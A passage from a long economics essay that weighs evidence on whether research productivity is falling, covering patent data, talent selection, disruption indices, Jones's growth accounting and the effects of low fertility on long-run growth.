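The most serious challenge to the study from growth theory is that researchers spread out over a growing number of products. Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young, and Peter Howitt each developed models in which this happens in papers from 1998 and 1999, almost twenty years before the study. Suppose that 1,000 researchers work on 10 products, and that later 10,000 researchers work on 100. Each product still has 100 researchers and improves as fast as before. National research productivity seems to have fallen tenfold, though no product has become harder to improve.

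The crop data contradict this account because corn has remained a single product since 1969, yet research on corn seed rose 23-fold. The chip data are less clear evidence against it because the industry now makes many more kinds of chip. Nintil's recalculation helps with this problem because it includes only companies that manufacture chips or supply the machines to make them, not those that design new kinds.

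A defender of the theory could reply that its products correspond to firms, as in Peretto's models. If more and more firms work on corn, research per firm could stay flat while total research on corn rises. But research effort rose about fourfold within the listed firms that Bloom and colleagues followed for three decades, and about 14-fold within those they followed for four. Research productivity stayed roughly constant in fewer than 5 percent of firms. This test is weaker than the one on crops because a growing firm may add products and spread its researchers among them.

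Research productivity for the whole economy fell 41-fold. It should have stayed constant if individual products got harder to improve but growth came from inventing new ones, such as the semiconductor after the combustion engine.

Peretto's later paper, *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2016), keeps the assumption that each firm makes its own product. Like Howitt's model, it also includes a resource in fixed supply, such as land. In Howitt's version, a growing variety of products would raise wages, but population growth leaves each person with less land, which lowers wages, and the two effects cancel. Research spending divided by wages is then a fair measure of research effort, and research productivity should be constant.

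According to Bloom and colleagues, Peretto's model gives the same result for some parameter values. Without the fixed resource, wages rise with the quality and variety of products, and measured research productivity should increase. A steep decline counts against both versions. The claim about variety still stands, and Peretto cites a large literature in which the number of products rises in line with population, over time and across countries. New products may well absorb some of the extra researchers, but not enough to keep the number of researchers per product constant.

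### Disputes over the measurements

Part of the measured decline in research productivity comes from counting ideas as percentage gains in TFP, because the same absolute gain is a smaller percentage when TFP is higher. TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so a 41-fold fall in the percentage gain per researcher is still about a 14-fold fall in the absolute gain.

Research productivity in chips rises instead of falling when measured by absolute gains rather than percentage growth. The number of transistors per chip grew about three-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as many transistors as one in 1971. The change makes no difference in medicine, where Bloom and colleagues already used absolute measures, counting years of life saved and new drugs. They did so because life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady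 number of years per decade, not by a steady percentage.

Percentages are still the right units for a question about growth rates. Nintil suggests that steady progress from exponentially rising inputs may be normal, and that models with constant research productivity were wrong from the start. Semi-endogenous theory implies much the same. The data show that, on average, problems have become harder faster than tools have improved, but they don't explain why. Nintil asks this question too and admits to having no good answer.

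Foreign research also contributes to US technology, so counting only US research is too narrow. Including foreign research does not support the null hypothesis, because it has grown quickly too. The number of researchers in the mostly rich countries of the OECD rose 3.4-fold between 1981 and the mid-2010s. With China and Russia included, it rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues conclude that broader counts would make the decline in research productivity about as large or larger. Nintil also cites a 2020 study by Boeing and Hünermund that applied the same method to firms in Germany and China and found the same pattern.

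Alexey Guzey and co-authors argue that economists should never use TFP as a measure of innovation. Their objection has some merit, because TFP also changes when an economy gets better or worse at putting workers and capital where they are most useful. Jones points out that TFP in Italy and Spain declined for two decades, though neither country can have lost its stock of ideas.

Jones estimates that US TFP has grown about 1.3 percent a year since the 1950s, and tentatively attributes 0.3 percentage points of that to better allocation, largely from declining discrimination against women and Black Americans. If ideas contributed only 1.0 percent a year, the same growth in research produced less technology than the 1.3 percent figure implies, and β would be about 30 percent higher. Allocation could instead have worsened in recent decades, in which case TFP growth would overstate the slowdown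 in ideas. But slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two in the 41-fold fall in research productivity, so a large fall would remain even if the slowdown were entirely a measurement error. The evidence on transistors, crop yields and deaths doesn't use TFP.

In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) criticise how Bloom and colleagues treat time. Bloom and colleagues mostly compare growth with research in the same period, but research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many later years and gradually loses value. Based on unusually rich records from agriculture, Alston and Pardey doubt that less productive researchers caused the productivity slowdown.

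A delay between research and its effects makes little difference by itself to the long-run trend. If research effort grows by 4.3 percent a year and takes 20 years to have an effect, the research that affects a given year is about 2.4 times smaller than that year's research effort, but it grows just as fast. Delays could distort comparisons over a decade or two, as in the firm data, or comparisons over periods when research growth changed sharply.

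Loss of value matters more. When pests adapt to a resistant crop, breeders have to do new research just to keep yields from falling. Researchers could therefore be as inventive as ever while a growing share of their work goes into maintaining earlier gains. This would change the explanation for falling research productivity, but growth would still require more and more research.

### Rising returns for firms

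*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025), the main recent re-estimate, seems to contradict the finding that research productivity has fallen. It uses US Census data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, including many small firms, to estimate the percentage by which a firm's output rises when its accumulated stock of research rises by 1 percent. It finds that this response has grown substantially, and that the return on an extra dollar of research has roughly doubled since the 1970s. It reports a similar result using patents as an alternative measure of ideas.

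They also argue that if research productivity in firms were falling by 8 to 10 percent a year, managers should have noticed and cut back, but research spending has grown strongly. This is suggestive, but firms can have good reasons to spend more on research even as it gets harder. A 1 percent improvement is worth more to a firm with a larger market, and chip makers expanded their research 18-fold for this kind of reason.

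The two studies also address different questions. Bloom and colleagues ask whether a constant amount of research can sustain constant growth. It cannot in the model that Ando and colleagues use, because old research loses value each year. Constant spending eventually only replaces what is lost, so the research stock and productivity stop rising. Sustained growth therefore requires rising research, as it does when β is above zero. The result that Ando and colleagues report implies that a given percentage increase in research now does more for the firm that pays for it, which is compatible with β well above zero.

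Research may benefit the economy less than it benefits the firms that do it. Ando and colleagues found that interest rates and the after-tax cost of research had both fallen, which should have led firms to invest until returns fell too. They infer that research now becomes obsolete faster, and support this with evidence that firms respond more strongly to their rivals' research than they used to. A firm can win all of a competitor's sales with a slightly better product, so its own return may be high while national productivity barely rises.

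Bloom and colleagues raise the related possibility that established firms have shifted towards defensive research to protect their market position, and also mention cuts in publicly funded basic research as a share of GDP. If these causes are partly responsible, better policy could recover some of the lost research productivity. But the 23-fold increase in research effort since the 1930s began long before the rise in rivalry, which Ando and colleagues date to about 1990, so rivalry can explain only the later part of the decline.

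## What patents, papers and firm records show

Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity by comparing the beginning of a long process with its end. Companies pay for research, researchers find ideas, and firms turn some of those ideas into products before productivity rises. If growth per researcher falls, good ideas may have become scarcer, or the economy may have become worse at turning ideas into growth. The blog post *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* compares this to a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating any faster, perhaps because its engine needs repairs or because it is climbing a hill.

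In the growth model, a high β means that ideas are getting harder to find, and a low σ, the exponent that links technology to output, means that new ideas raise output less. Productivity statistics measure only the combined effect, so a fall in σ looks the same as ideas getting harder to find. To separate the two, economists need a measure of ideas that does not depend on growth.

### From research to patents

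Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, use patents to measure new ideas. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records of almost every private employer outside farming from 1977 to 2021, then studied separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. In their data, research spending roughly tripled while the growth rate of sales per worker stayed about the same, which is the same puzzle as before.

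Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for inflation, rose to about 1.5 times their 1977–1981 level by 2012–2016. Among publicly listed firms, the ratio ended lower than it began. But listed firms hold a shrinking share of patents, and manufacturers' share fell from 78 percent in the late 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s. The firm-level evidence of Bloom and colleagues comes from listed firms and manufacturers, so it misses a growing part of US invention.

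Individual firms also seem to get more from extra research than they used to. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its accumulated research spending could expect about 20 percent more patents, compared with about 40 percent more by the 2010s. Returns to extra research within a firm still diminish, but less steeply than before.

A third test is whether firms obtain fewer patents than before for a given level of research. Fort and colleagues ran it with 18 combinations of data and found a clear long-run decline in only two. But one of those two is the most direct comparison, between patents granted and research spending. Patents grew much more slowly than expected from the rise in firms' research budgets, and Fort and colleagues accept this as some support for the view that ideas are getting harder to find.

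### From patents to growth

For the second step, they compared the growth of each firm's stock of patents with the growth of its sales per worker over five years. In 1977–1982, firms whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster tended to have sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. In 2012–2017, the figure was 3.7 points. It fluctuated in between, reaching 4.7 points in the mid-1980s, so the link has persisted but has not clearly strengthened since then.

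After allowing for patents, size and age, the growth that firms had in common rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about its 1977 level. A similar breakdown of total sales covers the firms that patent, which make up less than 1 percent of all firms. The table gives growth over each five-year period in percentage points, with some rounding.

| Period | Sales growth | Predicted by patents | Predicted by employment | Everything else |
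|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–1987 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–1992 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–1997 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Total | 70 | 19 | 26 | 25 |

The jump in 1987–1992 came partly from adding financial firms to the data. Patents predicted some growth in every period, even when sales fell, and just over a quarter of total growth. These are correlations, and a firm with a popular product may both grow faster and file more patents.

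A bigger difficulty is that the last column, "everything else", includes whatever firms gain from one another's ideas. Ideas matter so much in growth theory because people other than their inventors can use them, but a firm's own patents measure only what it gains from its own ideas. Fort and colleagues recognise this, and suggest that weaker spillovers between firms may explain part of the decline. The firm records cannot distinguish between two possible causes of weaker spillovers. Leading firms may be keeping rivals from using their ideas, which would be a failure of conversion. Or new ideas may be narrower and less useful to anyone else, which would mean that the most valuable kind of idea has become scarcer.

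### What a patent is worth

Patents per researcher can also rise when β is above zero. Suppose that 100 researchers produce 100 patents a year when 1,000 already exist, so the stock grows by 10 percent. Later, 300 researchers produce 450 patents a year when 9,000 exist, so the stock grows by 5 percent. Patents per researcher have risen by half, but growth per researcher has fallen by five-sixths. A β between zero and 1 produces this pattern. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply that an extra research dollar raises the growth rate of ideas.

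If every patent adds the same amount to technology, their results conflict with a β of 3, because patents per researcher should then have fallen. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a typical patent in 2015 contained as much new technology as one in 1977.

To check this, Fort and colleagues counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged with the personal computer and the internet, then fell, but ended above their starting level. However, the measure subtracts each year's average novelty before ranking the patents, so it would miss a uniform decline in novelty. Citations per research dollar also rose, but citations increase as the number of later patents grows, even if quality stays the same.

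According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, an earlier version of the study found that the stock-market value of the average patent had fallen. The essay concludes that markets now reward good inventions less, but the same fall would appear if the average invention had become less valuable.

Firms also use patents defensively, for example by surrounding a product with overlapping patents, known as a thicket, to deter competitors. For this reason, Fort and colleagues exclude firms' citations of their own patents. They also argue that if patents had become worse, the link between patents and growth should have weakened. This is a good reply to the charge that firms patent trivia, but it is weaker against blocking patents, which can raise their owners' sales without improving any technology. The study adjusts sales only for general inflation, so a firm that uses its market power to raise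 prices looks more productive.

Bloom and colleagues measured a 41-fold fall in research productivity, but only a factor of 1.7 came after the 1980s. Even if Fort and colleagues are right about the years since 1977, most of the fall came earlier. Samuel Kortum and others had already found patents per researcher falling in the older data, a finding that helped inspire semi-endogenous theory.

### The burden of knowledge

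As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or specialise more narrowly, so that each project needs more people. Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper. He found that as knowledge grew, inventors were older at their first invention and worked in larger teams.

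Research teams have grown even in economics, where expensive laboratories cannot be the reason. In *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration*, Chen, Qiao and Zhang (2025) studied nearly 500,000 publications and working papers since 1886 and found that the number of authors per paper has risen. Larger teams also wrote a growing share of the most cited papers. Teamwork therefore has benefits as well as costs, since three people may contribute more by writing one excellent paper together than by writing three ordinary ones.

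Starting later is harmful if researchers do their best work early. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that the quality of a scientist's work declines steadily over the career. The decline is easy to miss because abler scientists publish for longer and so are overrepresented among older authors. A late start wastes some of the best years if quality falls with age, but if it falls with time since the first publication, the decline is mostly postponed and less is lost.

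As Fort and colleagues point out, the link from these trends to national growth comes from Benjamin Jones's model. He did not test it directly against output. The burden of knowledge is also hard to reconcile with Fort and colleagues' first result. Larger teams cost more, so patents per research dollar should have fallen unless better tools offset the added cost or the average patent came to contain less.

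### Less disruptive papers and patents

Citations offer another way to judge whether new work matters as much as old work did. The disruption index is calculated from the later papers that cite a given paper. If they don't also cite the earlier work it built on, the paper seems to have replaced its predecessors, and its score moves towards 1. If they cite both, the paper has consolidated existing knowledge, and its score moves towards −1. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades.

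Holst and colleagues objected that gaps in the data produced the decline. When a database lists no references for a paper, it can't show whether later papers cite those references, so the paper automatically scores as highly disruptive. If such gaps are more common in older records, average scores will fall as record-keeping improves. In a 2025 reply, Park and colleagues used the critics' data and statistical model and still found a decline, about as large as the difference in scores between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

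Petersen and colleagues raised a different objection, finding that in 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, the decline in disruption was indistinguishable from noise after they controlled for other changes. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, reply that the steepest decline came between 1945 and 1990. They add that Petersen and colleagues left out papers with few references or very many citations, which may have removed disruptive work. Both sides could be right if disruption fell sharply before 1990 and little afterwards. In that case, the decline would be a poor explanation for the productivity slowdown after 2004.

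Wu and colleagues list 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. That count overstates the independent evidence, because Park, Leahey and Funk are among the list's five authors, the search began with papers that cite four articles on the index, and dozens of the studies use the same few databases.

Evidence that doesn't rely on citation data is more useful. Bowen and colleagues analysed the text of US patents and found that average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Studies of car models and mobile phones also report declines, but they are less convincing because the first products in any dataset have few predecessors to resemble and so look more novel. However, Macher and colleagues found a rebound in highly disruptive patents after 2008, especially in information technology.

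The average disruptiveness of papers can fall even if the number of important discoveries does not. In a study of 41 million papers, Li and colleagues found that the share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers held steady. The share fell because minor papers multiplied, and the surge in AI-assisted papers may lower the average further. Still, if ideas were getting harder to find, one would expect a much larger research workforce to produce only a constant number of major advances. Disruption also differs from economic value, since a paper that makes an existing method cheaper may do more for productivity than one that replaces it.

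### Lower average talent

Research productivity may also have fallen because researchers are now drawn from a wider pool. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, while research roughly tripled its share of the workforce. Their later estimate, with data up to 2021, is 52.6 percent. The decline comes mainly from the expansion of college education, which brought less able people into the pool of potential researchers. Selection among graduates became slightly tighter because a smaller share of them went into research.

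The estimate uses pay as a measure of researchers' ability. People who left research for other work earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin are less able than average. Researchers' pay has also become more unequal since 1960, which would happen if research had drawn in people with a wider range of ability. The estimate depends heavily on this rise in pay inequality, which can have other causes, such as employers paying more for the same skills.

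Test scores support the idea without relying on pay. Scientists and engineers in a US survey that began in 1997 had lower and more widely spread scores than those in a survey that began in 1979, while other workers' scores did not shift this way. Patent data also support the idea, since inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s drew about 42 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for year, field and team size. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the burden of knowledge could explain some of this gap, if newer inventors take longer to become productive.

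Average talent stops falling for this reason once research stops taking a larger share of workers, but a high β keeps making each further gain harder. When Ekerdt and Wu remove the temporary effect from the historical decline, predicted long-run growth is 1.85 times as high, or half a percentage point more a year, which implies a rise from about 0.6 to 1.1 percent. The forecast would then be slow growth instead of stagnation, but that growth would still depend on a growing population.

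### Ideas that do not spread

The case for weak conversion starts from the fact that national productivity depends on which firms produce the output. Suppose half of all workers are at a firm where each produces 80 units, and the other half are at a firm where each produces 120, for an average of 100. If half the workers at the first firm move to the second and produce 120 each, the average rises to 110 without any new ideas.

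Asterisk cites research by Ryan Decker and colleagues showing that this process has weakened in the United States. Productivity within the average firm grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share. The essay also cites Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who attribute most of the wider loss of business dynamism to lagging firms failing to catch up with leaders. Workers and customers not moving to more productive firms is a different problem from know-how not reaching less productive ones, although the essay treats the two as nearly the same.

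Worse allocation or weaker conversion could have slowed growth in recent decades, but neither can easily explain the long fall in research productivity. In the example, the average stays between 80 and 120 however workers are moved, so worse allocation lowers the level of income but slows growth only while allocation is getting worse. Weaker conversion could account for the whole decline since the 1930s only if conversion had become 41 times weaker and had kept weakening for as long as research kept expanding.

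Some measures of research productivity do not depend on markets or on whether lagging firms catch up. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip, for example, takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Asterisk suggests that crop yields might stall because farmers do not buy better seeds, even if breeders keep producing them. That could explain part of the result for crops, but adoption would have to fall a lot to match a 23-fold rise in research on corn seed. The growing difficulty of discovery remains the better explanation for the long decline, while weak conversion of discoveries into growth is a plausible cause of some of the slowdown since the early 2000s.

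### What this means for adding researchers

If the obstacle is making discoveries, growth will slow whenever research effort stops rising fast enough, and better markets can only delay the slowdown. Stagnation is less inevitable if the obstacle is turning discoveries into productivity gains, because governments could then raise growth for a time by making it easier for new firms to compete or for know-how to spread.

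Weak conversion might also limit what AI can add. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that millions of AI researchers might not bring a productivity boom if something other than a shortage of ideas is holding growth back. It suggests several possible causes, including slower diffusion of ideas between firms, slower growth in the labour supply, which has reduced the rate at which new firms start, and politically connected incumbents. (EIG, the Economic Innovation Group, is a think tank that employs Goldschlag, one of the authors of the patent study.)

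This conclusion also assumes that conversion gets worse as ideas multiply, for example because firms can adopt only so many new products and methods a year. Long-run growth depends on γ, which equals λσ/β, so a low σ has the same effect on it as a high β. With λ at 1, permanently doubling research effort raises output by 26 percent whether β is 3 and σ is 1, or β is 1.5 and σ is 1/2. If conversion is poor but stable, past growth already reflects it, and AI researchers would help as much as Bloom and colleagues' figures imply.

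In the patent study, patents predicted about half a percentage point of annual sales growth among the firms that hold them. By that rough estimate, doubling the growth rate of every firm's patent stock would add about another half point, not counting any benefit to other firms.

Some causes of falling research productivity may matter less for machines. Each new human researcher has to learn a field from the beginning, but a developer can copy a trained model without loss of capability. EIG accepts that AI could also raise output without inventing anything, by making existing services cheaper. Fort and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude models as an example of a single technology that raises productivity in many firms and industries, but warn that market structure could limit such gains.

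## What the theory predicts if people do all the research

If only people do research, long-run growth in income per person cannot exceed γ times population growth. With γ at 1/3 and a labour force growing by 1 percent a year, the limit is about 0.3 percent a year. Yet US income per person has grown by 2 percent a year. Jones explained the difference in 2021 by attributing more than 80 percent of US growth since 1950 to changes that have to end, which is the strongest argument for stagnation.

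### Where 2 percent growth came from

| Source of US growth since the 1950s | Percentage points a year | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | People cannot spend their whole lives in school |
| More people in work | 0.2 | The share in work cannot pass 100 percent |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 | Gains stop once people are in the jobs that suit them best |
| More of the workforce in research | 0.7 | The share in research cannot pass 100 percent |
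| A growing population | 0.3 | None within the model |

Schooling rose by slightly under a year per decade, and each extra year raises a worker's output by 5 to 7 percent. The share of Americans in work rose from about 55 to 62 percent as women took paid jobs. Capital added nothing, because it grew only as fast as output. That leaves total factor productivity growth of 1.3 percent a year, and new ideas account for 1.0 percentage points of that.

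The last two rows of the table are less certain than the rest. Jones could not work out both γ and the growth of research's share of the workforce from one number, the 1.0 points from ideas. He therefore set γ at 1/3 and labour force growth at 1 percent, which gives 0.3 points from population. The remaining 0.7 points imply that research's share grew by 2 percent a year.

Everything in the table except population growth is a level effect. A worker with 16 years of schooling produces more than one with 12, but the worker's children also need 16 years to reach the same point, so more schooling raises income only once. Schooling could replace population growth as a source of lasting growth only if children learned more per hour in proportion to what their parents knew, and Jones finds essentially no evidence for that. The demographers Marois and Lutz argue, in work summarised by the research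 institute IIASA (2026), that societies can thrive with few births if they invest in education and productivity. In this model, such investment makes people richer but does not keep growth going indefinitely.

If schooling and employment stopped rising, growth would fall from 2 percent to 1.3 percent. It would fall to 1.0 percent if the allocation of talent also had no room left to improve, and to 0.3 percent if research also stopped taking a larger share of workers. Schooling has already levelled off. Americans born in the 1880s got about 7 years of it and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but later cohorts seem to be getting slightly less.

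*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research needs spending as well as people and old knowledge becomes obsolete. Long-run growth in the model still depends on population growth, and spending more on research raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. In extreme versions of the model, where existing knowledge makes new ideas very hard to find, growth swings between high and low instead of settling down.

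### Slower growth in research and population

Research employment has continued to grow faster than the population, but by a smaller margin than before. Jones compares its growth before and after 2003. The last two columns of the table add the technology growth that each rate could sustain, which is a third of that rate when β is 3 and λ is 1.

| | Research growth before 2003 | Research growth 2003–2018 | Sustainable technology growth, before | Sustainable technology growth, after |
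|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| OECD countries | 4.1% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| OECD, China and Russia | 3.2% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The earlier period starts in 1981, or in 1991 for the widest group. If the lower rates last, long-run growth falls by 38 percent on the US figures and by 32 percent on the OECD figures. With China included, there is hardly any slowdown. Nobody knows how much weight to give China, because some of its research pushes the frontier forward and some helps it catch up.

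Once research's share of the workforce stops rising, the theory predicts that economic growth will depend on population growth, which is also slowing. The Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office projection that the US population will stop growing in 2056. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. Its central projection is a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

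Births have since fallen short of the UN's projections, by 9.3 percent in recent data for 37 countries. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) conclude in *Terra Incognita* that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the number of children per woman that keeps a population constant. This is about 2.1 in rich countries and nearer 2.2 worldwide, because more children die young in poor countries. They expect the world's population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

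Fertility could recover, but past evidence gives little reason to expect it. Geruso and Spears (2026) studied how many children women have over their whole lives in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, so that delayed births would not be mistaken for fewer births. Where that number has fallen low, it has not rebounded. Policies to encourage births can change annual fertility figures considerably without changing lifetime totals much.

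Small differences in fertility add up to large differences in population. If generations are 30 years apart and replacement fertility is 2.1 children per woman, fertility of 1.8 eventually shrinks a population by about 0.5 percent a year, and fertility of 1.5 by about 1.1 percent. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect fertility of about 1.5 in northern Europe, 1.2 in Latin America and close to 1 in East Asia.

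### Three paths for research effort

The idea production function turns such numbers into a forecast for technology. If β is 3 and λ is 1, the growth rate of A equals R divided by the cube of A. A constant number of researchers therefore adds the same amount to the cube of A every year, however advanced technology is.

Suppose that technology stands at 1 today and grows by 1.4 percent a year, the rate that past growth in research could sustain. Its cube then grows by three times as much, or 0.042 a year. After a century of constant research, the cube has risen from 1 to 5.2, and technology is the cube root of that, 1.73. For any path of research, the formulas, with λ at 1, are:

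level of technology = (1 + β × g₀ × K)^(1/β)

growth of technology = g₀ × r / (1 + β × g₀ × K)

Here g₀ is today's growth rate, and r is research effort relative to today's. K is the total research done over the next t years, measured in years of today's effort. If effort stays constant, K is t. If effort grows at rate n, K is (e^(nt) − 1)/n. If it shrinks at rate η, K is (1 − e^(−ηt))/η.

| | Research grows 1% a year | Research stays constant | Research shrinks 0.5% a year |
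|---|---|---|---|
| Growth today | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Growth after 25 years | 0.82% | 0.68% | 0.62% |
| Growth after 50 years | 0.62% | 0.45% | 0.38% |
| Growth after 100 years | 0.46% | 0.27% | 0.20% |
| K after 100 years | 172 | 100 | 79 |
| Technology after 100 years | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| In the very long run | Growth settles at 0.33% | Growth nears zero, but technology has no ceiling | Technology never passes 2.1 |

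Growth drops below 1 percent within 8 to 14 years on all three paths. The fastest and slowest paths are still only 0.2 percentage points apart after 25 years. The early slowdown happens almost entirely because research effort no longer grows at the 4.3 percent a year that Bloom and colleagues measured. Whether the population then grows or shrinks makes a big difference only in later centuries.

These three paths assume that research employment immediately stops growing faster than the population, which is more pessimistic than the record supports. US research employment grew by 2.1 percent a year in the latest period, and if that continued, technology growth would settle at 0.7 percent a year. The paths are better read as showing what would happen once the share of people in research stops rising, whenever that is.

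### How quickly growth falls

Jones measures the speed of the slowdown by a half-life, the time it takes growth to move halfway from its current rate, g₀, to its long-run rate, g*. The formula is:

half-life = ln((g₀ + g*) / g₀) / (β × g*)

He calculates it for a long-run rate of 1 percent.

| β | Half-life if growth starts at 2% | Half-life if growth starts at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 203 years | 112 years |
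| 1 | 41 years | 22 years |
| 3 | 14 years | 7 years |
| 5 | 8 years | 4 years |

With β at 3, growth that starts at 2 percent falls to 1.5 percent in 14 years. A high β speeds up the slowdown because each gain in technology makes the next one much harder. Faster initial growth also speeds it up, since technology reaches the harder levels sooner.

A lower long-run rate lengthens the half-life. If growth starts at 1.4 percent and its long-run rate is 0.33 percent, it takes about 21 years to fall halfway, to 0.87 percent.

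The formula also implies that slower research growth caused only a small part of the productivity slowdown of the early 2000s. US research growth did fall around 2003, and productivity growth fell soon after. But with β at 3, a drop in research growth from 3.4 to 2.1 percent lowers technology growth by only about 0.1 percentage points in the first ten years, while TFP growth fell by 0.6 points in Gordon's figures.

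### The Empty Planet

If research effort stays constant, technology keeps advancing without limit, though ever more slowly. If effort shrinks, technology approaches a ceiling, because the total research people will ever do is finite. If effort shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, for example, all future research adds up to only 200 years' worth at today's pace. Substituting 200 for K puts that ceiling at a technology level of 2.1, and the economy would take about 80 years to make half of that gain.

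In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) calls this the Empty Planet result, in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. He calls the alternative, in which population and income both grow forever, the Expanding Cosmos. The dividing line is a fertility rate slightly above two children per woman, and families have no particular reason to aim for that rate.

Fully endogenous theory, in which β is zero, also predicts that income levels off, because growth shrinks along with the number of researchers. In Jones's example, growth starts at 1 percent and the population falls by 1 percent a year. Income ends up 2.7 times as high as today if β is zero, but only 1.6 to 1.9 times with the estimates of Bloom and colleagues. Jones also reports that technology takes 85 to 133 years to make half of its remaining gain, but those figures fit a population that shrinks by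 0.5 percent a year. For a 1 percent decline, his formula gives about 50 to 75 years.

Capital per person settles at a constant level in a shrinking population, so people don't keep getting richer just because fewer of them share the same machines. Machines wear out by 3 to 5 percent a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent, and people have to keep replacing the machines.

Jones then lets parents choose how many children to have. They value their children but not the ideas those children might give everyone else, so they have fewer than would be best for society. A government could correct this with subsidies for having children. But if it waits too long, even the best policy won't restore growth, because there will be so much knowledge per person that an extra child's ideas add almost nothing to it.

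In his calibration, this point comes when TFP growth falls to about 0.1 percent a year. If research shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, as on the path above, that would take more than 170 years, so the trap is hardly an urgent reason for policy. Jones says his results are not a forecast, and he lists several ways out, including much longer lives, a growing share of people from groups that have many children, and machines that help to produce ideas. But his model also assumes that knowledge is never lost. If it decayed at a constant rate, living standards would fall instead of levelling off.

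### Fewer workers and fewer new firms

Slower population growth may also affect how well an economy uses its ideas. *Population Growth and Firm-Product Dynamics* (Peters and Walsh, 2022) starts from the fall in US labour force growth from 3 percent a year in the late 1970s to about 1 percent. In its model, the number of products has to grow in line with the population in the long run, because slower growth would raise profits per product without limit and attract new firms, while faster growth would eliminate profits and nobody would start a firm.

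Slower population growth therefore means fewer new products, and the whole reduction comes from new firms. Existing firms keep innovating at the same rate, face fewer challengers, and add more products as they age. When Peters and Walsh fit the model to US data, the slowdown in labour force growth explains a substantial share of the fall in the rates at which firms enter and leave the market. The slowdown raises markups, the gap between prices and costs, by only about 1 percent.

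Income growth rises at first. When fewer newcomers threaten existing products, each product is worth more to its owner. The economy therefore supports more products per worker, and the greater variety raises incomes. This lasts for about a decade, or about two decades in the earlier *Population Growth and Firm Dynamics* (2021). After that, growth falls below its old rate. Demography might therefore explain some of the lost dynamism that other economists attribute to market power or slow diffusion of know-how. But the initial boost makes it a poor explanation for slow growth in the years right after labour force growth declines.

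Their long-run outlook is also less bleak than the Empty Planet, because the economy in their model still grows when its population is constant. In the basic version, firms improve their existing products at a fixed rate, regardless of how the population changes. This assumption is optimistic, since Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling within firms as well as across the economy.

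### Has low fertility slowed growth so far?

Data from the past seven decades show no sign that fewer births harm productivity. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) summarises a study by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues that compared countries with different birth rates in 1950. Countries with one fewer birth per 100 people that year had about 26 percent higher GDP per worker by 2020. Lower birth rates also went with faster TFP growth and more patents on labour-saving technology, perhaps because scarce workers give firms a reason to automate. A comparison of 722 local areas in the US gave similar results for wages.

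This comparison is good evidence that a country can prosper with few births, but much weaker evidence that the whole world could, because each country compared could use ideas from all the others, and the total number of researchers rose throughout the period.

Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, includes the effect of low fertility on technology and still expects the overall harm to living standards to be small and slow to arrive. Raising fertility back to replacement would lower living standards for several decades, since children consume long before they work. His result fits the table of research paths, where population makes little difference for the first generation. The larger cause of the slowdown is that the share of workers in research cannot grow forever, and his result does not change that.

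### The dispute over γ

The value of γ matters more than any population projection, and economists know little about it. Jones's value of 1/3 comes from national trends. Two studies he cites instead use historical migrations, which changed the population of some regions for reasons that had little to do with the regions' prospects. One finds values of 0.7 to 1.3 from European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920. The other finds 0.89 from the resettlement of Germans in West Germany after the Second World War.

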